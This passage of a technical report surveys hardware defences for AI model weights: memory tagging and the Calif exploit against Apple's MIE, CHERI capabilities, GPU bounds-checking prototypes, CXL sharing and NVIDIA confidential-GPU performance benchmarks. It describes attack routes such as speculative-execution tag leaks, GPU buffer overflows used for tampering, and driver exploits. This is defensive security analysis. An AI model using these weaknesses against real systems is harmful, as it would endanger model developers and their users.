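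An attacker who can learn the labels does not have to guess them. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's 2025 account of its tagging system, cites two studies, StickyTags and TikTag, which found that Google's Pixel phones leaked this information. Modern processors predict which instructions will be needed, run them early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. On the Pixels, this left timing differences that depended on whether the labels matched, which attackers could use to bypass MTE in the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel.

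Capabilities do not share this weakness, because the validity tag is not a secret. An attacker who knows the tag is set still cannot set it on forged data. Speculative execution could still leak the protected data on a CHERI machine, and the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge lists a 2025 doctoral thesis on how to prevent that.

Apple considered the original MTE too weak for defence and worked with Arm on an improved version. Its Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines this with several other measures:

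- The memory allocators keep different types of data apart, and use labels mainly to protect small blocks of the same type from one another.
- The processor checks labels immediately. MTE also has a mode that reports mismatches late, which gives an attacker time to act.
- Code that strays out of a labelled block can no longer freely reach unlabelled memory, such as a program's global variables.
- Apple designed the chip so that labels cannot influence its guesswork, and changes the source of random labels frequently.

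Apple's attack team tried to rebuild earlier real-world attacks to work against Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) and failed every time, even after swapping in new bugs. Apple acknowledges that MIE does not stop some bugs, such as an overflow from one field to another within a single block of memory, but calls them extremely rare.

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack to corrupt macOS kernel memory on an M5 chip with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) switched on. The attack gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Calif found the bugs on 25 April and had a working attack by 1 May, with help from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model. Calif reported the attack to Apple in person and withheld the technical details until Apple could issue a fix.

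This attack required an existing account on the machine, so it is only one step in the long exploit chains that spyware companies use against phones. But it shows that a small expert team with a strong AI model can beat the best commercially available tagging system in a week. A developer of frontier models should assume that its attackers have that kind of expertise and a strong AI model.

Wang (2026), in *Enhancing temporal safety of CHERI-enabled language runtimes with ARM Memory Tagging Extension*, explores combining tagging with capabilities by adding Arm's labels to CHERI. Capabilities check bounds quickly, but sweeping for pointers to freed memory takes time, and labels might catch some uses of that memory sooner.

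### What a buyer can get in 2026

No CHERI server processor is on sale. *CHERI Products*, a list kept by the industry group CHERI Alliance, has six pieces of hardware: three boards for developers, including Morello; two processor designs that chipmakers can license; and one chip, SCI Semiconductor's ICENI.

ICENI is a microcontroller that runs at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), which announced the first batch in March. By September, SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and said demand exceeded its production capacity. A chip like this might serve as one of the small security controllers inside a server, but it could not run the server's operating system or supply a GPU with data.

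The processors that could run Linux are further behind:

- Codasip's X730 is a 64-bit design for licensing. Customers who want to try it get a board with a reprogrammable chip that imitates the processor.
- CHERI-Mocha is an open-source design that the non-profit lowRISC (2026) released in March. It runs on simulators and reprogrammable chips, and lowRISC is still looking for partners to manufacture it. Its funding lasts until 2028.

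RISC-V International has not finished standardising the CHERI extension. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) lists limited production silicon and limited commercial demand among the main barriers. These two probably sustain each other, since chipmakers want orders before they build a server processor and customers can't order one that doesn't exist. The assessment lists telecoms, defence and embedded systems among the near-term opportunities, but not AI datacentres.

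### Memory-safe languages

Developers can also prevent memory bugs by writing in a language that doesn't allow them. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and Apple's Swift is also designed to be memory-safe. Neither needs a new processor, so a company that wants to protect its weights this year can rewrite the code that parses requests in Rust and run it on the servers it already has.

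The usual reply is that old code remains in use, since an inference server depends on an operating system, drivers and numerical libraries written largely in C and C++. Chisnall estimates that rewriting the roughly 100 million lines of code behind one CHERI desktop would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, whereas a small university team ported the same code to CHERI. Chisnall has a commercial interest in selling chips, and the estimate seems to assume that people do the rewriting. If AI systems can translate the code, the estimate could be far too high. Someone would still have to check that the new version behaves like the old one and that every supplier of a driver or library had switched too.

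Safe languages also have gaps. Rust programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks by marking sections of code as "unsafe", as low-level code often requires. SCI Semiconductor's *CHERIoT and Rust on ICENI* (2026) points out that capabilities cover these sections too, along with any C code in the same program. The compiler's checks also aren't designed to stop a dishonest programmer. A hostile library can use unsafe code to read memory that belongs to the rest of the program, which a compartment would prevent.

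Apple's choices suggest that safe languages and hardware protection complement each other. It writes new code in Swift and has rewritten selected components in it, but still spent five years building MIE to protect the remaining code. For AI servers, safe languages fairly clearly come first, because they are available now, unlike capability hardware. Developers can start with code that handles outside data, where a remote intruder is most likely to get in.

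## Prototype tests of memory safety on GPUs and accelerators

Capabilities on a server's main processor would not protect the programs that run on the GPU. Developers write most of these programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, or in OpenCL. Both are based on C and C++ and allow the same memory errors.

### Memory errors in GPU programs

*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at AMD found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU programs from standard benchmark suites. Researchers use these suites to compare GPUs, so many people had already run the code with these bugs.

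GPU hardware stops few of these errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, found that an NVIDIA GPU halted a program for a stray write only if the write crossed a 2-megabyte boundary, so other buffers within the same 2 megabytes were unprotected.

Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error, and ran them on three NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and GH200 datacentre models. In 108 of the programs the error was an out-of-bounds access, and 104 of those accesses succeeded on all three GPUs. NVIDIA's checking tool, memcheck, caught only 14 of the 108. The tests include rare kinds of error as well as common ones, so its miss rate on real bugs may not be 87%, but a developer who relies on memcheck alone will miss whole categories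 of error.

Attackers can use memory-safety bugs against AI models. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that began with a buffer overflow in deep-learning code. The attackers took control of the GPU program, ran their own code, and disabled the functions that made the model's main decisions.

That was tampering, and a memory bug is better suited to tampering than to theft. One stray write may be enough to damage a model, but if a stray read returned 1 kilobyte of weights per request, a thief would need a billion requests to collect 1 terabyte. The thief would instead have to use the bug to take over the program and then find another way to get the weights out.

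### Why capabilities cost more on a GPU

The main obstacle to putting capabilities on a GPU is the number of threads, the strands of work that a program runs at the same time. NVIDIA's GA100, the chip design behind the A100, has 128 cores, and each can keep 2,048 threads in progress, for a total of 262,144. Every thread has its own registers, small, fast stores for the values it is working on, and registers already take up a large part of the chip.

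CHERI registers have to be wide enough to hold capabilities, so on a 32-bit processor each one grows from 32 bits to 65, including the validity tag. Lee and colleagues ruled out larger registers on GPUs because of this 103% increase.

### The CHERI GPU

Naylor and colleagues at Cambridge found that a GPU can avoid most of the extra storage CHERI requires. They added CHERI to SIMTight, an open-source GPU design, and ran one core with 2,048 threads on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits.

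A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally carry out the same instruction together. When each thread in a warp reads a different weight from the same array, the 32 pointers have different addresses but identical bounds and permissions. The prototype detects this and stores the 33 bits of bounds, permissions and tag once for the whole warp, instead of 32 times (1,056 bits). If the threads hold pointers to different arrays, it stores these bits separately, which only one of the 14 test programs needed.

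The technique cut the extra register storage from 103% to 14%. No test program used more than half of the registers for capabilities, so Naylor and colleagues forecast that a compiler that keeps capabilities in half of the registers would reduce the figure to 7%. They estimate an increase of less than 3.5% for a whole GPU, because registers are only part of its on-chip memory.

CHERI also needs extra circuits to handle bounds. GPU programs check bounds constantly but rarely set them, so the designers gave each of the core's 32 processing lanes its own circuit for checking bounds and had all the lanes share one for setting them. Naylor and colleagues report that this reduced the extra logic CHERI requires by 44%, from 32% of the logic in a core without CHERI to 18%. They expect a lower percentage on a commercial GPU, whose cores contain much more circuitry.

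The test programs took 1.6% longer on average, and none needed changes to its source code. CHERI slows ordinary processors more, mainly because programs on them store and load more pointers. The small slowdown is consistent with the llama.cpp result on Morello.

The prototype catches out-of-bounds accesses and prevents forged pointers. Naylor and colleagues left compartments and protection for freed memory on the GPU to future work.

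### Software alternatives

Memory-safe languages are less attractive on a GPU than on the main processor. Naylor and colleagues rewrote their test programs in Rust, and the bounds checks alone slowed the programs by 34%. The compiler can often remove unnecessary checks from ordinary code, but in GPU code each thread computes its own position in an array, and the compiler usually can't verify that the position is valid. Rust also forbids several threads from writing to one array at the same time, which GPU programs do routinely.

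Bounds checks add less overhead in languages designed for GPUs. The developers of Futhark, in which programmers describe operations on whole arrays, report an average overhead of 6%. In return, programmers give up some control over the hardware, which is a drawback for inference code because developers often tune it by hand for a particular GPU.

Developers can also look for errors before they deploy the code. *CuFuzz* (2026) describes a tool that runs CUDA programs on many generated inputs, but it finds only the errors those inputs trigger. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses AI agents to prove that existing CUDA code is memory-safe under stated assumptions, and such a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Neither method needs a new GPU. If the assumptions are right, a proof could make hardware checks unnecessary for that program, though not for the libraries and drivers around it.

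### Checking an accelerator from outside

Only the manufacturer can add capabilities to an accelerator's cores. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) leave the accelerator unchanged and put a separate circuit, CapChecker, between it and memory (*Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*).

Before a task starts, a CHERI main processor sends CapChecker a capability for each buffer the task may use, over a connection the accelerator cannot reach. CapChecker then checks every memory request from the accelerator against the matching capability and blocks any that falls outside the bounds or lacks permission. If the accelerator writes over a capability in memory, CapChecker clears the validity tag, so a hostile accelerator task cannot forge capabilities for the main processor to use.

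Most servers already restrict accelerators' memory access with an IOMMU, but it works in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and cannot separate two buffers on the same page. CapChecker can set bounds that are exact to the byte, and it needs fewer entries for large buffers. If server memory holds a 125-gigabyte share of a model's weights for one accelerator, an IOMMU needs about 30 million entries to cover it with 4-kilobyte pages, or about 60,000 with 2-megabyte pages. CapChecker needs one entry if the weights are in a single buffer.

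Cheng and colleagues tested CapChecker with 19 small accelerator designs. It increased run time by 1.4% on average and circuit area by about 15%. One very short program took 30% longer. They did not time an IOMMU on the same programs, so the results don't show which of the two is faster.

The byte-level precision depends on the accelerator. Some accelerators have a separate connection for each buffer, which identifies the capability that applies. Others send everything through one connection, so CapChecker relies on a label in the top bits of the address, and an overflow can change that label. On these accelerators, CapChecker still keeps tasks apart but can't reliably separate the buffers within a task.

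Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and Google's TPUs because these chips manage memory while they run. They say the method suits chips that leave memory management to the main processor, such as those from Cerebras, which run large language models, but they did not test it on such a chip. In April 2026, Cheng still listed dynamic memory management as future work in *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*.

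Naylor and colleagues doubt that an external checker can do much to protect a GPU. It could not identify which pointer produced each address, and it could not protect memory inside the GPU. The second problem is serious for model weights, because a checker on the path to server memory could check the transfer that loads the weights, but not the later reads from the GPU's own memory. To cover those reads, the manufacturer would have to build a checker into the GPU package.

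### GPUArmor and the designs before it

Three other designs keep pointers at their normal size and store the bounds in a separate table. They differ mainly in how they find the right entry.

Lee and colleagues' GPUShield numbers each buffer and puts an encrypted form of the number in the unused top bits of the pointer. New hardware uses the number to look up the buffer's bounds. With 57-bit addresses, only seven bits are free, enough for 128 buffers. Lee and colleagues surveyed 145 benchmark programs and found none with more than 34 buffers, but researchers at NVIDIA later found more than 128 in five of the 28 workloads they studied. Naylor and colleagues point out that GPUShield lets some pointers skip the bounds check to save time, and that an attacker who can forge one of these can reach any address.

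cuCatch, from NVIDIA, is a debugging tool that needs no new hardware. A modified compiler inserts the checks into the program. It caught 71.4% of 56 test errors, compared with 35.7% for NVIDIA's existing tool and an estimated 42.8% for GPUShield.

Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *GPUArmor*, moved cuCatch's checks into hardware. They noticed that even programs with more than a thousand buffers use fewer than eight at a time. A tiny store in each core, holding the bounds of eight buffers, therefore nearly always has the right entry, so the full table can be slow and compact. GPUArmor also puts a random 7-bit label in each pointer, as memory tagging does, to catch pointers to memory that the program has freed and reused. The designers calculate that this catches 99.2% of such errors.

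| | GPUShield | cuCatch | GPUArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Hardware, driver and compiler | Compiler and driver | Hardware, compiler and runtime library |
| Tested on | Simulated NVIDIA and Intel GPUs | Real RTX 2080 Ti | Simulated GA100 |
| Programs tested | 105 | 176 | 28 |
| Average slowdown | 0.8% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Extra memory | About 0.0005% | Up to 12.5%, plus a fixed 160 MB | About 0.0005% |
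| Buffers it can protect | 128 | About 1 million | No fixed limit |
| Catches use of freed memory | No | Some cases | Nearly all cases |

The slowdowns come from different programs, so they are not directly comparable. When Ibn Ziad and colleagues ran cuCatch on GPUArmor's simulator, its average slowdown was 29% instead of 19%.

GPUArmor's 2.3% slowdown is relative to programs that already contain the extra instructions, but in which those instructions do nothing. Including them slows programs by up to another 5%, so the full slowdown could be around 7%. A second version, which needs no recompiling but gives weaker guarantees, slowed unmodified programs by 2.2%. On a wider set that included matrix multiplication and a recommendation model, it slowed programs by 6%, or by under 4% when each core had room for 16 buffers.

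GPUArmor stores 32 bytes for each buffer, whatever its size, so its memory savings matter for large models. If a GPU holds 125 gigabytes of weights, cuCatch's table could take up another 15.6 gigabytes, and Arm-style memory tags would need 3.9 gigabytes.

This also exposes a weakness for AI servers. GPUArmor recognises only buffers that a program requests from CUDA, but AI frameworks commonly request a few very large blocks and divide them up themselves to save time. If the weights and a user's data are in the same block, GPUArmor treats them as one buffer and does not stop an overflow from one into the other. Ibn Ziad and colleagues suggest connecting GPUArmor to the frameworks' own allocators. With CHERI, the allocator would similarly have to set narrower bounds on each piece it hands out.

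### Memory shared between machines

Some datacentres are starting to pool memory among many servers and accelerators. Compute Express Link (CXL), an industry standard built on PCIe, supports this. Stark, Markettos and Moore (2023) argue in *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?* that CXL's protection is too coarse and that capabilities would be better.

Under CXL 3.0, released in August 2022, each server or device can reach at most eight regions of a shared memory unit, so the regions have to be large. An operator can hide parts of a region, but only in blocks of at least 64 megabytes. The standard has no common way to control one device's access to another's memory. To pass a few kilobytes of results from one accelerator to another, an operator may therefore have to expose a region that also contains weights.

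With capabilities, the first accelerator could grant access to exactly those kilobytes. The difficulty is to stop a dishonest device from forging or widening a grant. Stark and colleagues consider three arrangements:

- A central authority keeps every capability in one table. This is simple, but the table fills up when thousands of devices share memory.
- Each device's hardware handles capabilities correctly and trusts the others to do the same. This scales better but fails if one device is malicious.
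- Each capability carries a cryptographic signature. A device can narrow the grant before passing it on, but widening it requires a secret key that the device does not have. Even a hostile device can safely hold such a capability.

They favour the signed version where devices may be hostile, but nobody had built it into low-level hardware when they wrote. Withdrawing access is also harder once copies have spread. Their analysis doesn't cover NVLink or later versions of CXL.

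### What a datacentre GPU would need

The CHERI GPU has one core, no caches and 32-bit addresses, which can reach only 4 gigabytes. A datacentre GPU has more than a hundred cores and needs 64-bit addresses, which would make its capabilities 128 bits long. The prototype also lacks tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do most of the arithmetic in a large language model. Its tests include matrix multiplication, but they run it on ordinary arithmetic circuits.

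GPUArmor's simulator models a real datacentre GPU from 2020. The main tests use scientific software, 5G decoding and graphics. Neither team tested a large language model.

NVIDIA keeps its chip designs, compiler and much of its driver software closed, so university researchers have to use far simpler open-source GPUs. NVIDIA's own researchers could modify its compiler and use its internal simulator, but outsiders cannot easily repeat their tests. Any of these designs would reach datacentre GPUs only if the manufacturers chose to include it.

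If a manufacturer adopted these designs, the main benefit would be protection against attackers who exploit a bug in a GPU program by sending it malicious input. They could no longer use an overflow to change weights in a separate buffer or copy them into the model's output. On a CHERI GPU, they also couldn't overwrite a pointer to redirect the program to their own code, as the attack on the deep-learning model did. CapChecker would stop a hostile task on a shared accelerator from reading another task's buffers.

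Other attacks would still be possible. GPUShield and CapChecker both assume a trustworthy driver, because the driver sets the bounds, but GPUBreach exploited bugs in the driver. A program with permission to read the weights can still copy them. Rowhammer changes memory without any out-of-bounds access, and could corrupt the stored bounds as well as the weights. An administrator who controls the driver can use it to gain access to the weights.

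### What simulators and FPGAs leave open

A simulator is good for estimating how many extra steps a known program will take and for comparing many versions of a design without building each one. GPUArmor found in simulation that more than eight entries per core brought little further benefit on its main workloads. But a simulation can miss overheads that appear only when engineers lay out the circuits.

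An FPGA test provides stronger evidence because the circuits exist and run real software. Naylor and colleagues' core ran at 180 MHz with and without CHERI, which suggests that the bounds checks don't limit its clock speed. The commercial GPU in the cuCatch tests ran at 1,710 MHz. Circuits are much faster on a finished chip than on an FPGA, but the FPGA test can't show whether a bounds check would fit into a clock cycle as short as that GPU's, or how much power it would use across a hundred cores.

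Morello, a CHERI CPU, had a far larger slowdown than its designers estimate for a well-optimised successor. The first CHERI GPU on a commercial chip could similarly have a larger slowdown than the 1.6% of its prototype.

The security results also come mostly from analysis. GPUArmor's detection rate follows from the number of possible labels, and Cheng and colleagues assessed CapChecker by working through a list of known types of weakness. Neither paper reports an attempt by outside attackers to break the design. Calif's attack on Apple's memory tagging showed why such attempts matter.

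## Confidential computing with GPUs: how it works and what benchmarks show

No chipmaker sells a memory-safe GPU, but confidential GPUs, meant to keep out whoever controls the machine, are already on the market.

NVIDIA's version joins a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor to a protected region of the GPU's memory, and these two enclaves exchange encrypted data over PCIe. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU does and controls the GPU's settings, so the GPU's protection depends on the processor's.

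### The processor side: Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) turn a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time, but cannot read its contents.

Encryption provides part of the protection. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data with that key when writing to the memory modules and decrypts them when reading them back, so the data are in plaintext only inside the processor.

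Encryption alone would still let a hostile hypervisor overwrite a virtual machine's memory or swap one page for another. Intel therefore uses a small program, the TDX module, to manage the translation tables for private memory. AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page and check it before letting the hypervisor write to that page. Earlier versions of AMD's SEV lacked this table, which is why Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues list a dozen studies that found weaknesses across the two designs.

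### One protected model load, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run a one-terabyte model on a rented server with eight GPUs. The encrypted weights are in cloud storage, and the developer's key service holds the key.

The operator first switches the GPUs to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. Each GPU then starts in stages, and at each stage a small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. The GPU also records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and settings. Any change to the firmware would change its hash.

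In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million register locations that the host can address. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what each of these 1,042 does, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless.

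Next, the hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine from a starting image containing the operating system and serving software. The processor measures the image as it loads.

The GPU driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on a secret with the GPU through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties compute the same secret without sending it. The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, with separate ones for commands, error reports and copying in each direction.

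Both chips must now prove what they are. The processor signs the virtual machine's measurements, and the GPU signs a report of up to 64 measurements with a key that traces back to a secret NVIDIA burned into the chip. A program called a verifier checks the chain of certificates behind that key, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and rejects the GPU if any of them don't match.

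NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this evidence leads to the release of the decryption key:

1. An agent inside the virtual machine sends the evidence from both chips to the key service.
2. The key service forwards it to an attestation service, which compares it with the developer's policy and the approved measurements. It may pass the GPU's part to a verification service run by NVIDIA.
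3. If everything matches, the agent receives a token, which it uses to request the key.
4. The key service delivers the key into the virtual machine's protected memory.

The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the developer ships the weights as an encrypted container image, a standard package for cloud software, so existing tools can distribute them. Customers can also check the enclave's attestation before sending any data.

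The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and places them in a *bounce buffer* in ordinary shared memory. The host can read this buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The GPU then fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.

On the GPU chip, circuits called copy engines check that nobody has altered the data, decrypt it, and write it to the protected region. The compute cores then read the weights as plaintext. The hardware stops the cores from reaching memory outside the protected region, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves that region.

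The host can still learn something from the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that commands to the GPU were encrypted, but much of the information about those commands was not. They also found that the timing of large transfers revealed their size. They did not recover any weights this way.

### What each party still has to trust

The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, is large:

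- the main processor, its microcode, and either Intel's TDX module or the firmware of AMD's security processor
- the GPU, the microcontrollers inside it and their firmware
- all the software in the virtual machine, including the operating system, NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries, and the serving program
- the key service, the attestation service and the reference values they use
- the signing keys and certificate services of NVIDIA and the processor's maker
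- in an eight-GPU Hopper server, the NVLink switches and the wiring between GPUs

With confidential computing, the model developer no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the management controller, the storage system or the cloud company's administrators. This is a real gain, but outsiders cannot inspect much of what the developer must still trust. Gu and colleagues could not assess the route that CUDA programs use to send data, because NVIDIA does not publish the code.

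The developer still relies on the cloud company to keep skilled attackers away from the hardware. The developer also depends on NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, signs its firmware, certifies its identity, publishes the reference values and reports which certificates are no longer valid. A developer who runs the verifier in-house still needs NVIDIA's reference values. An attacker who stole NVIDIA's signing keys might be able to pass off a fake GPU as genuine.

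Customers must trust the same hardware. Unless they can read the serving program's source code, they must also trust that program not to store or leak their prompts.

The cloud company must also protect itself from the tenant. It cannot look inside the virtual machine to check for hostile code, so it depends on the hypervisor and the IOMMU to contain the tenant.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has released three generations of confidential GPUs, and the protected area has grown from one GPU to a whole rack.

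| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected system | 1, or all 8 in a server | 1 at first, later up to 8 | 72 |
| Link to the main processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Access control; no encryption documented | Protected; method not stated |
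| Main processor's enclave | TDX or SEV-SNP | TDX or SEV-SNP | On NVIDIA's own Arm-based processor |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, so a technician who managed to tap those links could read whatever crossed them.

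Blackwell's multi-GPU support arrived late. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200. A customer later reported eight B200s working with a newer driver, in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

The release notes list two other limits. Neither Blackwell nor Hopper's eight-GPU mode could replace its encryption keys while running, so the operator had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones. Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. When a model is too large for one server, the GPUs must therefore send data to other servers through the main processor, which is slower.

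Rubin, which NVIDIA says is in full production, partly solves this problem by making the protected system larger. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Those processors are NVIDIA's own Arm design, so years of research on TDX and SEV-SNP is weak evidence of how well their enclaves will resist attack.

NVIDIA also offers "Confidential Bare-Metal", which gives an AI developer control of a dedicated machine and lets the developer check it without relying on the infrastructure provider. The developer then has to secure the machine's whole operating system as well as a virtual machine.

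Hopper GPUs block outside access to their memory but do not encrypt it. Accounts of Blackwell conflict, but NVIDIA's own documents can narrow the disagreement.

Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the B200's GPU memory, but they did not test any security property, and NVIDIA's documents do not support the statement. The white paper describes encryption of data entering and leaving the GPU, and the release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. Memory encryption would be a selling point, so NVIDIA would probably mention it if the B200 had it.

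On its product page for Rubin, NVIDIA promises to protect GPU memory but doesn't explain how. Encrypted buses don't show that the memory itself is encrypted, because data can travel encrypted between chips and still be stored in plaintext. Until NVIDIA documents stronger protection, developers should assume that an attacker who gets past the access controls on any of the three can read the weights.

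### The Blackwell benchmark

Asad and Grunseid measured how much this protection reduces speed. They used one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test with and without confidential computing on the same disks and GPUs. They tested models from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, mainly with SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs.

| Model | GPUs | Software and workload | Loss of throughput |
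|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | SGLang as shipped | 34–39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | vLLM as shipped | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | SGLang, without overlapped copying | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | SGLang with fixes | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 8 | SGLang with fixes, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 4 | SGLang with fixes, long answers | 1.5% |
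| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 8 | SGLang with fixes, short answers | 14.4% |

Throughput is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the system produces per second, and latency is how long users wait for them. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang, confidential computing raised the wait for the first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time between later tokens from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. It raised Nemotron's latency by only about 2% at the same load.

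Encryption did not slow the GPU's arithmetic. The losses came from communication, in three places.

**Commands to the GPU.** The main processor sends the GPU a command to start each small program, and in confidential mode every command passes through an encrypted channel. This raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Producing one token for each user in a batch can take about 180 commands, so the total delay is at least 2 milliseconds.

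The remedy is a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of commands so that the GPU can replay them all on a single instruction. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one. Asad and Grunseid's rule of 12 extra microseconds per command is a minimum. The slowdown in the test without a graph averaged about 20 microseconds per command, and they measured 31 on an eight-GPU system.

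**Copying tokens back.** SGLang normally copies each new token to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the copy holds up the program that schedules the GPU's work, so the GPU sits idle. This idle time accounts for most of Qwen3-8B's performance loss. Nemotron's design rules out the overlap even in normal mode, so it lost little performance this way. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a worker thread, which restored the overlap and nearly eliminated the loss on a single GPU.

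They also made smaller fixes. SGLang times different versions of each GPU program and chooses the fastest, but confidential mode disables the usual timer to prevent side-channel attacks, so they substituted another clock to keep the choice reliable.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data, and made small writes take about four times as long to arrive. In the forum thread, NVIDIA had predicted no loss of performance. Software cannot remove this overhead, but an operator can reduce the traffic.

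One way to reduce the slowdown from encryption is to use fewer GPUs for each copy of the model. MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs ran at 94% of its eight-GPU speed and lost half as much speed to encryption. Another way is to change how the model is split across GPUs. In *tensor parallelism*, several GPUs share the work of each layer and must combine their results at every layer. Mixture-of-experts models such as MiniMax-M2.7, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can instead keep different "experts" on different GPUs.

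Most of the NVLink loss occurs while the model processes the prompt. Longer answers spread this one-time loss over more tokens, so the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to about 3% with 2,048-token answers. A service that classifies documents in a few words would therefore lose a larger percentage than one that generates code.

Loading the weights also takes longer. The rate of 10 gigabytes a second over encrypted PCIe comes from a single-GPU test, but Asad and Grunseid also report 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At 3.5 gigabytes a second, a 125-gigabyte share of a model takes 36 seconds to load, instead of about 2.4. This delay occurs only when the service starts. Confidential mode also reserves 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory but does not increase power use.

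These measurements are noisy. The same eight-GPU test gave a loss of 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another, so Asad and Grunseid repeated it five times in each of two sessions to get the 2.8% and 3.6% in the table. Their normal-mode tests also ran in virtual machines, so an operator who now runs models directly on the hardware might lose a little more by moving to a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, start-up time or models spread over several servers.

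### NVIDIA's 98% and the older Hopper figures

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with confidential computing. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs at seven load levels and two prompt lengths. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5% across the 14 results. The average drop was 3.9%, which leaves about 96% of normal throughput, and only two results reached 98%.

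NVIDIA used SGLang with fixes for confidential mode, as Asad and Grunseid did. It left SGLang's symmetric-memory option off in the baseline, which may have made normal mode slower than it could be. NVIDIA recorded the time to the first token but left it out of the results table, although encrypted traffic between GPUs should affect this measure most.

The two sets of results agree fairly well, with a well-configured Blackwell system losing a few percent of its performance. Neither source is clearly disinterested, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the loss looks small. But their paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the tests and reports the bad results along with the good ones.

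For earlier systems, Jain and colleagues cite a latency overhead of roughly 10% to 20%, from two academic studies that include measurements of the H100. Much of the improvement over those systems probably comes from better software rather than Blackwell's hardware, because unmodified software still lost a third of its throughput on a B200.

Suppose a large service needs the output of 1,000 GPUs running in normal mode. With a 3% loss, it would need 1,000 ÷ 0.97, or about 1,031 GPUs. The 31 extra GPUs would require four more eight-GPU servers. At NVIDIA's worst result of 7.5%, the service would need 82 extra GPUs, and at the 38.9% loss of unmodified SGLang it would need 637. An operator who tests confidential computing with the wrong software could easily conclude that it is unaffordable.

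### CloakLM: scattering the weights

The weights are probably in plaintext in GPU memory, so a second defence there could be useful. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, software intended to make a stolen copy of that memory hard to use.

It is meant for three kinds of attacker:

- another tenant or a compromised machine that reaches GPU memory through the management network or spare PCIe capacity
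- another customer's GPU on the same NVLink fabric
- a person with physical access who taps the PCIe link

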